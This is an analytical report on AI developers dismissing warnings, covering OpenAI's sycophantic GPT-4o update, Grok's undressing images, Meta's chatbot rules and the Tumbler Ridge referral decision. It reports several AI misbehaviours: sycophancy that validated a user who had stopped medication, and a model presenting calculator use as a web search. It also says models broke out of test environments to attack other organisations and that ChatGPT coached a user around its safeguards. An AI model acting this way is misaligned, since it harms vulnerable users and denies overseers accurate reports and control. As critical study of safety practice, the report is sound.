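OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. During training, the model writes answers to prompts, and software scores the answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

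OpenAI's April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The engineers made many candidate models and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The offline evaluations generally looked good too.

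Then the Model Behavior team tried HH and said that it felt off. According to the newspaper, the team complained that HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's account is vaguer and mentions only tone, style and a feeling that something was off. If the newspaper is right, the testers had described the actual fault and lacked only numbers to support their complaint.

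They had no number because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. The people deciding therefore weighed good scores against what OpenAI called "subjective flags", and they went with the scores.

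OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies they reported. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour ChatGPT was insisting that the user was a divine messenger.

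OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday, when the ChatGPT teams met to look for the cause. They concluded they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked.

### Why the tests could not show the harm

OpenAI used the thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure of success in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to flatter users could pass the test by flattering them. Choosing the most popular of several candidates made the problem worse, since the most popular one may well have been the most flattering.

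Researchers already knew about this danger. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI staff and MIT researchers published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), which cited evidence that an AI may use sycophancy "to increase user preference ratings".

The good A/B result should have reassured anyone very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers say a model feels off for 60% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, since odd models are common. Their complaint then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. If users like flattering models as often as they like models that are really better, a good A/B result is equally likely whether or not the model is faulty, and the probability stays at 25%. If flattery pleases users more reliably than real improvement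 does, the good result should make the company more suspicious.

If there is a 25% chance that the model is faulty, holding the launch is better when releasing a faulty model is more than three times as bad as delaying a sound one. This follows from the threshold rule used earlier for flags. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little from a short delay.

Averages also hide harm to a small number of people. Phang and colleagues warned that effects on heavy users "may not be noticeable when averaging" across the whole platform. Those users can even make the average look better, because someone who stays up all night talking to a chatbot and returns the next day counts as a satisfied user. If 0.07% of the people in a test became so absorbed that they used ChatGPT ten times as much as everyone else, average use would rise by about 0.6%, which would look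 like a small success.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a rating does. Allan Brooks's delusion developed over three weeks, and he might have given many individual answers a thumbs-up in that time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the rollback, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

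The public disliked a model that test users had preferred. One likely reason is that people enjoy praise for their own business ideas, and realise that the model praises everything only when they see other people's screenshots.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored the March version, which staff called GG, as the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. Altman counted that version among the ones that were too sycophantic.

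HH was the default for only about four days, so it cannot explain the emails that reached Altman in March or the case of Brooks, whose conversation about pi began in May. Any part the model played in his delusion must have come from GG or a later version of GPT-4o.

An A/B test would not easily have revealed the problem with GG, because a flaw that the new and current versions share does not show up in the difference between them. The public complaints had a similar limitation. People noticed HH because it was suddenly worse than what they were used to, but they were already used to the flattery that remained once it was gone. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model until August.

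### A study of heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the findings on heavy use that OpenAI had by March. OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the full period. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

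On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely but socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, had less contact with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

Phang and colleagues found a similar concentration in ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but some in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

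This research was behind the proposed break reminders, which lapsed for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The colleagues who thought the study was too weak had a point. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so they could not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and more than 60% of the recruits did not finish. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so usage accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

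The study was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 has about an even chance of including no such users. The heaviest user in the experiment averaged just under 28 minutes a day, whereas the usage alleged in Brooks's lawsuit comes to over 14 hours a day. The experiment included no marathon sessions, so it could not show whether they were dangerous.

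These are good reasons to run a larger study, but not to shelve the reminders. A message suggesting a break is at worst annoying, and a company can remove it in a day, so fairly weak evidence justifies trying it. OpenAI could have shown it to a random sample of users and compared them with the rest. It would have had to choose the measure carefully, because a reminder that works reduces the time people spend on ChatGPT and would look like a failure if judged by usage.

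OpenAI applied different standards of evidence to the two decisions. It launched HH based on a test that could not have detected the harm, but staff doubted a harmless precaution because the study behind it was imperfect.

### What research on earlier disasters explains

Historians and sociologists have studied ignored warnings for decades. Their best-known ideas explain parts of the AI cases, though none fits the HH launch very well.

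In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack in December 1941. American officials had plenty of signals (evidence that pointed to the attack) but also a great deal of noise (evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia). The signals were scattered among several agencies, and nobody at the centre put them together. Wohlstetter also warned against hindsight, writing that there was good evidence for all the wrong interpretations, which "appeared wrong only after the event" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

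This fairly describes OpenAI in March 2025, when its leaders had the strange emails and its researchers had the findings on heavy use. The economist Thomas Schelling's warning in the book's foreword about "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely" fits even better. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests focused on malicious users, a familiar danger, while the model was flattering people who meant no harm.

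Wohlstetter's account does not explain the launch itself, because the signal was not lost in noise and no enemy was concealing its plans. OpenAI weighed the testers' warning against the test results. It could have postponed the release and tested HH for sycophancy, as Anthropic could already do with its own models, whereas the American commanders in Hawaii had no way to stage the attack as a test.

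The shelved reminders better fit another of Schelling's observations, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces. He wrote that people fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and by then it is usually too late. Waiting for more evidence can be sensible. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more, which depends partly on how fast the situation is changing. At OpenAI, people were using the product every day while the reminders were shelved.

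In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) used public inquiries into three disasters to argue that each had an incubation period in the years before it, when events that contradicted the organisation's beliefs built up unnoticed. During this period, organisations neglected complaints from outsiders, played down emerging danger and focused on "decoy" problems instead of larger ones.

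In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* recounts that the heap stood on springs marked on the Ordnance Survey map and that the tip complex had slid twice before. The local council had complained to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. One of the board's engineers claimed to have inspected the heap after the complaint, but he had not.

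Brooks's exchange with OpenAI's support desk clearly shows an outsider's complaint having no effect. Employees can also be treated as outsiders. Tombs (1990), writing about the fire and explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, applied the idea to workers whose managers do not accept that they have a legitimate say on safety. Shane Jones was in much the same position at Microsoft, where his reports about the company's image generator went to an address that did not forward them to the product's managers.

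Turner's idea of a decoy also helps explain what happened after HH. The update was embarrassing and obviously faulty, and OpenAI could remove it in a day. This drew attention to the worst version of the model and away from the ordinary one, which people kept using for months. This interpretation fits the dates, but it is uncertain because OpenAI was also working on safety for vulnerable users by June.

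The launch of HH is a poor example of incubation, however. According to *Barry Turner*, a review of Turner's work, he distinguished disasters that grow out of unnoticed events from accidents caused only by a bad response to a recognised warning. By that test, HH was an accident. Turner's model also ends the incubation period with an event that nobody can miss. A flattering chatbot harms people one at a time, in private, so such an event may never happen and the incubation period can continue.

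The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. The shuttle came back safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage that the design was not supposed to allow. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each step looks reasonable compared with the previous one, so it can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, she also blamed NASA's structure and competitive environment, which affected what people there knew and how they interpreted it.

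Restoring GG looks like a small case of normalisation. OpenAI's chief executive agreed that GG was too sycophantic, and the company's published guidelines instructed its models not to be, but GG seemed acceptable compared with HH. Testing each version against the last encourages this drift, because a model can become slightly more flattering with every update without any single update looking alarming.

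The evidence for such a drift at OpenAI is thin, though. It covers a couple of updates over a few weeks, whereas NASA had years of flights. NASA's engineers could also compare a record of damaged seals with a design standard. OpenAI had a rule against flattery but did not measure flattery before a release, so its staff could not have known how far the model had moved from the rule. Nobody had come to regard HH as normal either, since testers objected before the launch and OpenAI reversed the update within days.

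### Four reasons for dismissing a warning

Companies usually dismiss a warning on the grounds that the case is rare, the user is to blame, the problem is already fixed, or nobody can reproduce it, and any of these can be true.

Altman argued from rarity when he wrote on X that serious problems could arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Rarity is a good reason not to act if the harm is mild or the product has few users, but it is a weak one for ChatGPT, where 0.07% of weekly users is 560,000 people. The group at risk may also be larger than Altman implied. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable and could, by some studies, make up 5% to 15% of the population. A company that makes this argument should say how many people it means and how badly the product could hurt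 them. Rarity can still justify choosing a narrow remedy, such as a reminder in very long sessions, over a change that affects everyone.

Blaming the user is reasonable when the harm takes determined effort that few people would make, but much less so when an ordinary request is enough, as it was with Grok. Blame is harder to assign for emotional harm because, as Phang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to distinguish a model that pushes someone into an attachment from one that allows an attachment the person already wanted. They found that heavy users who had written their own instructions for ChatGPT triggered the classifiers about as often as those who had not, which is weak evidence that people had not simply configured the chatbot to be intimate.

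Before a company says a problem is fixed, it needs to test the current version for the whole failure mode, not just for the examples in the complaint. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. He was partly right. That month, Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But they found it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, which is how Brooks's trouble had developed. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

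Because a chatbot's answers vary, failing to reproduce a problem is weak evidence against it unless testers tried many times. If a fault appears in one attempt out of a hundred, someone who tries ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 attempts. Testers also have to match the user's conditions. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, so an engineer using a fresh account might get a sensible answer where the user got a delusional one. Testers can reasonably dismiss a report they can't reproduce if they have made enough attempts with the same version, a similar memory and a conversation of similar length.

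### What OpenAI promised afterwards

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that launching HH had been "the wrong call". It promised to consider blocking a launch if testers judged that there were problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

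In July 2025, Georgetown Law could not tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also had not explained who approved the April launch.

Some later evidence suggests that OpenAI took sycophancy seriously. GPT-5 was less validating, and by 2026 the company's contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. But the more important promise concerns faults that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure. A sycophancy test would probably have stopped HH, but it will not help the next time testers sense a problem they cannot identify and the metrics look good.

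Outsiders have little chance of knowing whether OpenAI now listens to its testers in that situation. The public may never hear about a model if OpenAI blocks its launch, or about an objection if OpenAI overrules it and nothing goes wrong. The doubts about HH became known only because the launch failed visibly. OpenAI could let outsiders judge by stating, with each release, whether its expert testers had objected and, if so, why it went ahead.

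## What developers gain and lose by acting early

A company that published its testers' objections would supply evidence to anyone who later sued it over the product. It therefore has a reason to keep a well-founded warning private, and it has stronger reasons not to act on one.

Restricting a feature harms the developer immediately and in ways it can measure. People use the product less or cancel their subscriptions, some complain of censorship, and a rival may offer whatever the developer has removed. Delay can bring lawsuits, investigations and a worse reputation, but these come later, if at all, and other people suffer most of the harm in the meantime.

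Suppose that leaving a feature unrestricted for another month would cause $50 million of harm, while restricting it would cost the developer $10 million in lost business. If the developer expected to pay for all the harm, it would restrict the feature. If it expected to pay for only a tenth, through settlements, fines and lost customers, waiting would be cheaper, at $5 million. Acting early would make financial sense only if the developer expected to bear more than a fifth of the harm.

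How much of the harm from misuse falls on the developer depends on who is hurt. An annoyed subscriber can cancel, and the developer loses money within weeks. A woman whose photo a stranger has altered with the system may not be a customer, so she can put pressure on the developer only by suing it or by getting a regulator or the press interested.

Delay can still expose developers to expensive lawsuits and to bans. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for PBS that some countries banned Grok after the undressing scandal. In August 2026 Fortune reported on an $18 billion settlement by Meta. New Mexico's attorney general criticised the settlement for leaving out child protections the state had already won at trial. New Mexico's own case was about Facebook and Instagram rather than chatbots, so the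 sum shows only how large such settlements can be.

### What a written record does in court

In an American negligence case, the person suing generally must show that the harm was foreseeable. An internal report describing the harm is strong evidence of this, and lawyers can demand such reports before trial. If managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a jury may also award punitive damages, which punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and put off cheap improvements.

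Ignorance is a poor defence for a company that chose not to look for misuse, because courts also consider what it should have known. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated deliberately avoiding a fact one believes is probably true as equivalent to knowing it. A company is usually in the worst legal position when it has a clear report on file and has not responded to it. Fixing the problem carries less legal risk than managers may fear, because the federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the company had been negligent.

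Chatbot makers also have to worry about legal liability. American law gives platforms broad protection for what their users post, but courts have not settled how far this covers text that a company's own chatbot writes. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School drew this distinction between hosting troubling material and producing it.

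We can only infer how much these legal worries affected the delays. No developer in these cases has said it avoided looking for a harm because it feared a lawsuit. Even Shane Jones says he never learned why Microsoft's lawyers wanted his public letter deleted.

### Staffing and priorities at xAI

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It reports that after Musk left his government post in May 2025, he repeatedly championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok. Weeks later, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. The Post obtained Ani's instructions, which told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Common Sense Media (2026) found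 that the app also sent notifications prompting users to continue sexual scenarios and rewarded regular use by unlocking special clothing for the characters. This is good evidence that xAI designed the companions to keep people talking.

The company also loosened its rules for staff. It had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but two of the Post's sources said this had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to undress people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That single estimate suggests that the refusal xAI introduced in May covered very little.

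Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. In June, a post on X about Grok undressing women and editing their photos got more than 27 million views. In September, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) summarised a Business Insider investigation in which twelve workers described large amounts of explicit material, including requests for AI-generated child abuse images.

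For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap in this case, because the team handled dangers such as cyberweapons, and a small group of senior leaders also worked on product safety and model behaviour. But three of those leaders announced their departures in early December, a few weeks before xAI added the "Edit Image" button.

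The evidence about Musk's own attitude is more mixed. A former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the same person complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" with its rivals. This source was anonymous, and disappointed former staff may exaggerate. A named engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Musk publicly stated his priorities in February 2026, when he told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and that whoever moves faster will lead, according to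 Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

The scandal seems to have made Grok more popular. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted that Grok was topping app-store rankings. The evidence shows that xAI wanted more usage, relaxed its rules on sexual material and received warnings, but not that anyone decided to keep the undressing feature running because it attracted users. Confusion about who was responsible, or a general dislike of restrictions, could also have caused the delay in acting. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

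The company has since advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect violations in areas such as child safety. It could presumably have hired for that work earlier.

### Code Orange at OpenAI

Soon after OpenAI released the safer GPT-5, managers began to worry about its usage. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

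The memo's 5% growth goal gives managers little reason to oppose protections for a few people at serious risk. Losing all of the 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania would have cancelled roughly a seventieth of the growth OpenAI wanted. Making the chatbot less warm for everyone could drive away far more users. Managers trying to meet the goal would therefore probably prefer break reminders and crisis messages to a general reduction in flattery, even if reducing flattery protected more people.

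The goal fits with Altman's announcement that month of a friendlier ChatGPT with a personality users could choose. This does not prove that the goal caused the change, since Altman attributed it to progress on mental health. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson said that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. A useful product would also have many returning users, but the daily count includes someone who cannot stop using ChatGPT in the same way as someone who returns for help with homework.

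OpenAI executives gave a more explicit reason for overriding a warning, The New York Times revealed in September 2026 (Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The warning concerned OpenAI's own tests rather than misuse by customers.

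### Meta's written rules for chatbots

A company can put a harmful policy in writing without anyone in authority stopping it, as happened at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document said it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters text carried by Global News.

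Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it that month, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. It later said that including those passages had been an error. US senator Edward Markey called their inclusion inexplicable and again urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters five months after the Reuters story.

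The approvals make it hard to blame one careless employee, but they don't show why the staff approved the passage. The staff may have wanted more engaging chatbots, or they may have been distinguishing romance from explicit sex without thinking hard enough about children. The written permission for romantic conversation also remained in place after Meta restricted sexual role-play with minors in April. Someone working on that restriction could have found the passage by reading the company's rules.

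### Does it matter who gets hurt?

If developers respond mainly to their own losses, we would expect them to take days to fix failures that annoy most paying users and months to fix those that hurt non-users or a small minority. The table compares this prediction with the response times given earlier for ten cases.

| Case | Who was mainly affected | Time to first measure | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
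| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users generally | about 2 days | yes |
| Claude bugs, August 2025 | a few users, then many | 6 days after complaints jumped | partly |
| Claude Code's shorter thinking, March 2026 | programmers using Claude Code | about a month | no |
| Delusional conversations with GPT-4o | a small minority of users | about 5 months | yes |
| Microsoft's image generator | people shown images they had not asked for | about 3 months | yes |
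| Bing Chat's hostile replies | some early users | about 3 months | yes |
| Grok's undressing images | people in the photos | under a month, but 8 months to the paywall | partly |
| Character.AI | minors | under a month from the lawsuit | no |
| Meta's chatbots | minors | under a month | no |
| Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, February 2025 | users seeking accurate answers | immediately, by xAI's account | unclear |

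Four cases fit the pattern, three do not, and the others are ambiguous. Even the April update fits less clearly than it seems to, because test users had liked it, the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and nobody has shown that most subscribers disliked it. Claude Code is a clear exception. Its users were the customers Anthropic would want to keep, but the company had deliberately chosen the faster setting.

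Public embarrassment explains some of the exceptions better. In February 2025 users noticed that someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI executive, Igor Babuschkin, told them the company had reverted the instruction immediately. Meta and Character.AI also acted soon after bad publicity or a lawsuit. Publicity makes the developer face more of the consequences of a harm, even if the people hurt are not its customers. But it is not always enough, since the June post with 27 million views did not lead xAI to stop the undressing.

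Whether developers act early seems to depend less on how many people are at risk than on whether anyone notices. Independent security researchers found flaws that would have let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs, and they told the Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. The flaws endangered ordinary users, who had no way of knowing about them and so no reason to complain.

The hypothesis fits broad restrictions better than first measures. xAI, Meta and Character.AI all put off broad restrictions for months. A company can refuse one phrase at almost no cost, but it loses a group of users if it ends open-ended chats for everyone under 18. A better rule might be that developers make cheap changes quickly once a problem becomes public, and put off expensive ones when the people harmed have little power over the developers' revenue.

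This revised rule fits the table partly because it was drawn from those cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Engineering difficulty could also explain some delays, since training a new model that resists delusional thinking takes longer than a rollback. That explanation is weaker for Grok, because adding a paywall requires no retraining.

### The case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. The best argument for it is that laboratories cannot reproduce the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people with different habits and problems. A safety team would have struggled to invent Allan Brooks's conversation about pi, for example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue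 that most pre-release tests give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative and look like tests to the model.

OpenAI argues in its published philosophy that if AI improves gradually, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the critic thezvi strongly disagreed with several of the company's assumptions but considered the document strong if one accepts them.

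Early restriction can also hurt people who have come to rely on a chatbot, as some of Replika's users had. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suddenly changing the chatbot's personality could distress many of them, including some who were coping well, so a developer that restricts everything at the first complaint would do considerable harm. These users are easy to overlook because an incident database is much more likely to record a harmful answer than the loss of a helpful one.

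David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, rejects the company's approach. He helped draft its framework for severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he announced his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, writing that "the time for trial and error is over". He argues that trial and error inevitably produces failures, and that their stakes grow as models become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wants precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake does not cause a disaster.

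Robinson described a culture of "perpetual sprints" rather than blaming careless individuals, and called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, according to LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). Each launch adds to the chance of a serious failure. As an illustration, if that chance were 5% per launch, 12 launches would have a 46% chance of at least one serious failure. At 10% per launch, the chance would be 72%. A company that launches often therefore needs a very low failure rate if even one failure would be unacceptable.

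OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives this some support, stating that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced ones. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) says only that OpenAI delayed a release, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Either way, the company held something back, but it did so after the attack on Hugging Face, and executives had refused to slow the earlier tests when employees warned them.

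OpenAI has also shown that a developer can find more problems before release than the case for iterative deployment implies. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers took about 1.3 million past conversations, removed the old model's last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

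The method supports both sides, because its data comes from earlier releases. Some harms would also still appear only in use. The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so on a service handling a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 5,000 times daily. And because the new model writes only one answer per conversation, the method could test its reply to someone already deep in a delusion, but not whether three weeks of its answers would have led to the delusion.

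Iterative deployment is a reasonable defence for failures that a developer could not have found in advance and can quickly reverse. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model in a day, but nobody can reliably recall a sexualised image once strangers have copied it. The defence also depends on the developer correcting the failures it finds. By December 2025, xAI had months of real requests to undress people, and it could have tested the new editing tool on those requests before adding its button to everyone's pictures.

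## When a chat suggests that a user may hurt someone

No test can show whether a particular user will carry out an attack. When a chat suggests that someone might, the company has little besides the text to help it decide whether to tell the police or the person's family. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, which it banned without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself.

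### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI confirmed the main facts sixteen days after the shooting, in a letter from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

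The evidence of a dispute inside the company is weaker. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some urged leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered alerting the police, which confirms that there was a discussion. O'Leary mentioned neither the number of staff nor any disagreement.

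Later accounts put the staff's view more strongly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is nearly the wording of OpenAI's test for a referral. If that is right, the staff thought the case met the test and the leaders disagreed. The Journal's sources said only that some employees saw an indication of potential violence. Those employees may have accepted that the case didn't meet the test but wanted to call the police anyway, which would mean the test was at fault.

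The chats would help settle this. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. In early December, a judge in California ordered the release of the conversations with most redactions removed, as The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports.

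The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, the Journal reported. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) adds that police had been there after she started a fire while on drugs, and that she had apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall.

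A call from OpenAI would probably have told the police a lot. Suppose that, judged by the chats alone, such a user has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, and that a police record like this one is 50 times as common among attackers as among other people who write such things. Anyone who knew about both would put the chance at nearly 5%. But nobody could combine them, because OpenAI could not see the police record and the police could not see the chats.

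### A credible and imminent risk

OpenAI's test in 2025 required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A reviewer had to judge whether the user was talking about injuring another person, seemed to mean it and be capable of it, and could do it soon. A named target and access to a weapon make a threat more credible, and a date makes it imminent. In February 2026 O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence with ChatGPT. This implies that reviewers had been looking for all three, though she did not describe them as a formal requirement.

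Requiring users to mention a target, a weapon and a time excludes most people at an early stage of planning, since they have not yet chosen a day or perhaps a victim. It also excludes people who have chosen but don't tell the chatbot. Suppose that 40% of users who are planning an attack mention a target, 40% mention a weapon and 25% mention a time. If the three are independent, only 4% mention them all. The details probably tend to appear together, but even then the share cannot exceed 25%, because only 25% mention a time. Requiring at least two of the three would find 28% of these users if the details are independent, seven times as many, but it would also flag more users who mean no harm, such as novelists.

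Imminence is the hardest part of the test to justify in this case. The shooting took place about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date in June could have said that the danger was not imminent. But "imminent" need not mean "within days". In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a British Columbia case about when a danger to the public overrides a lawyer's duty of secrecy, the Supreme Court of Canada also required an imminent risk. It held, however, that a threat can be urgent even if it concerns the future, and that a clear and serious threat does not always need a time limit.

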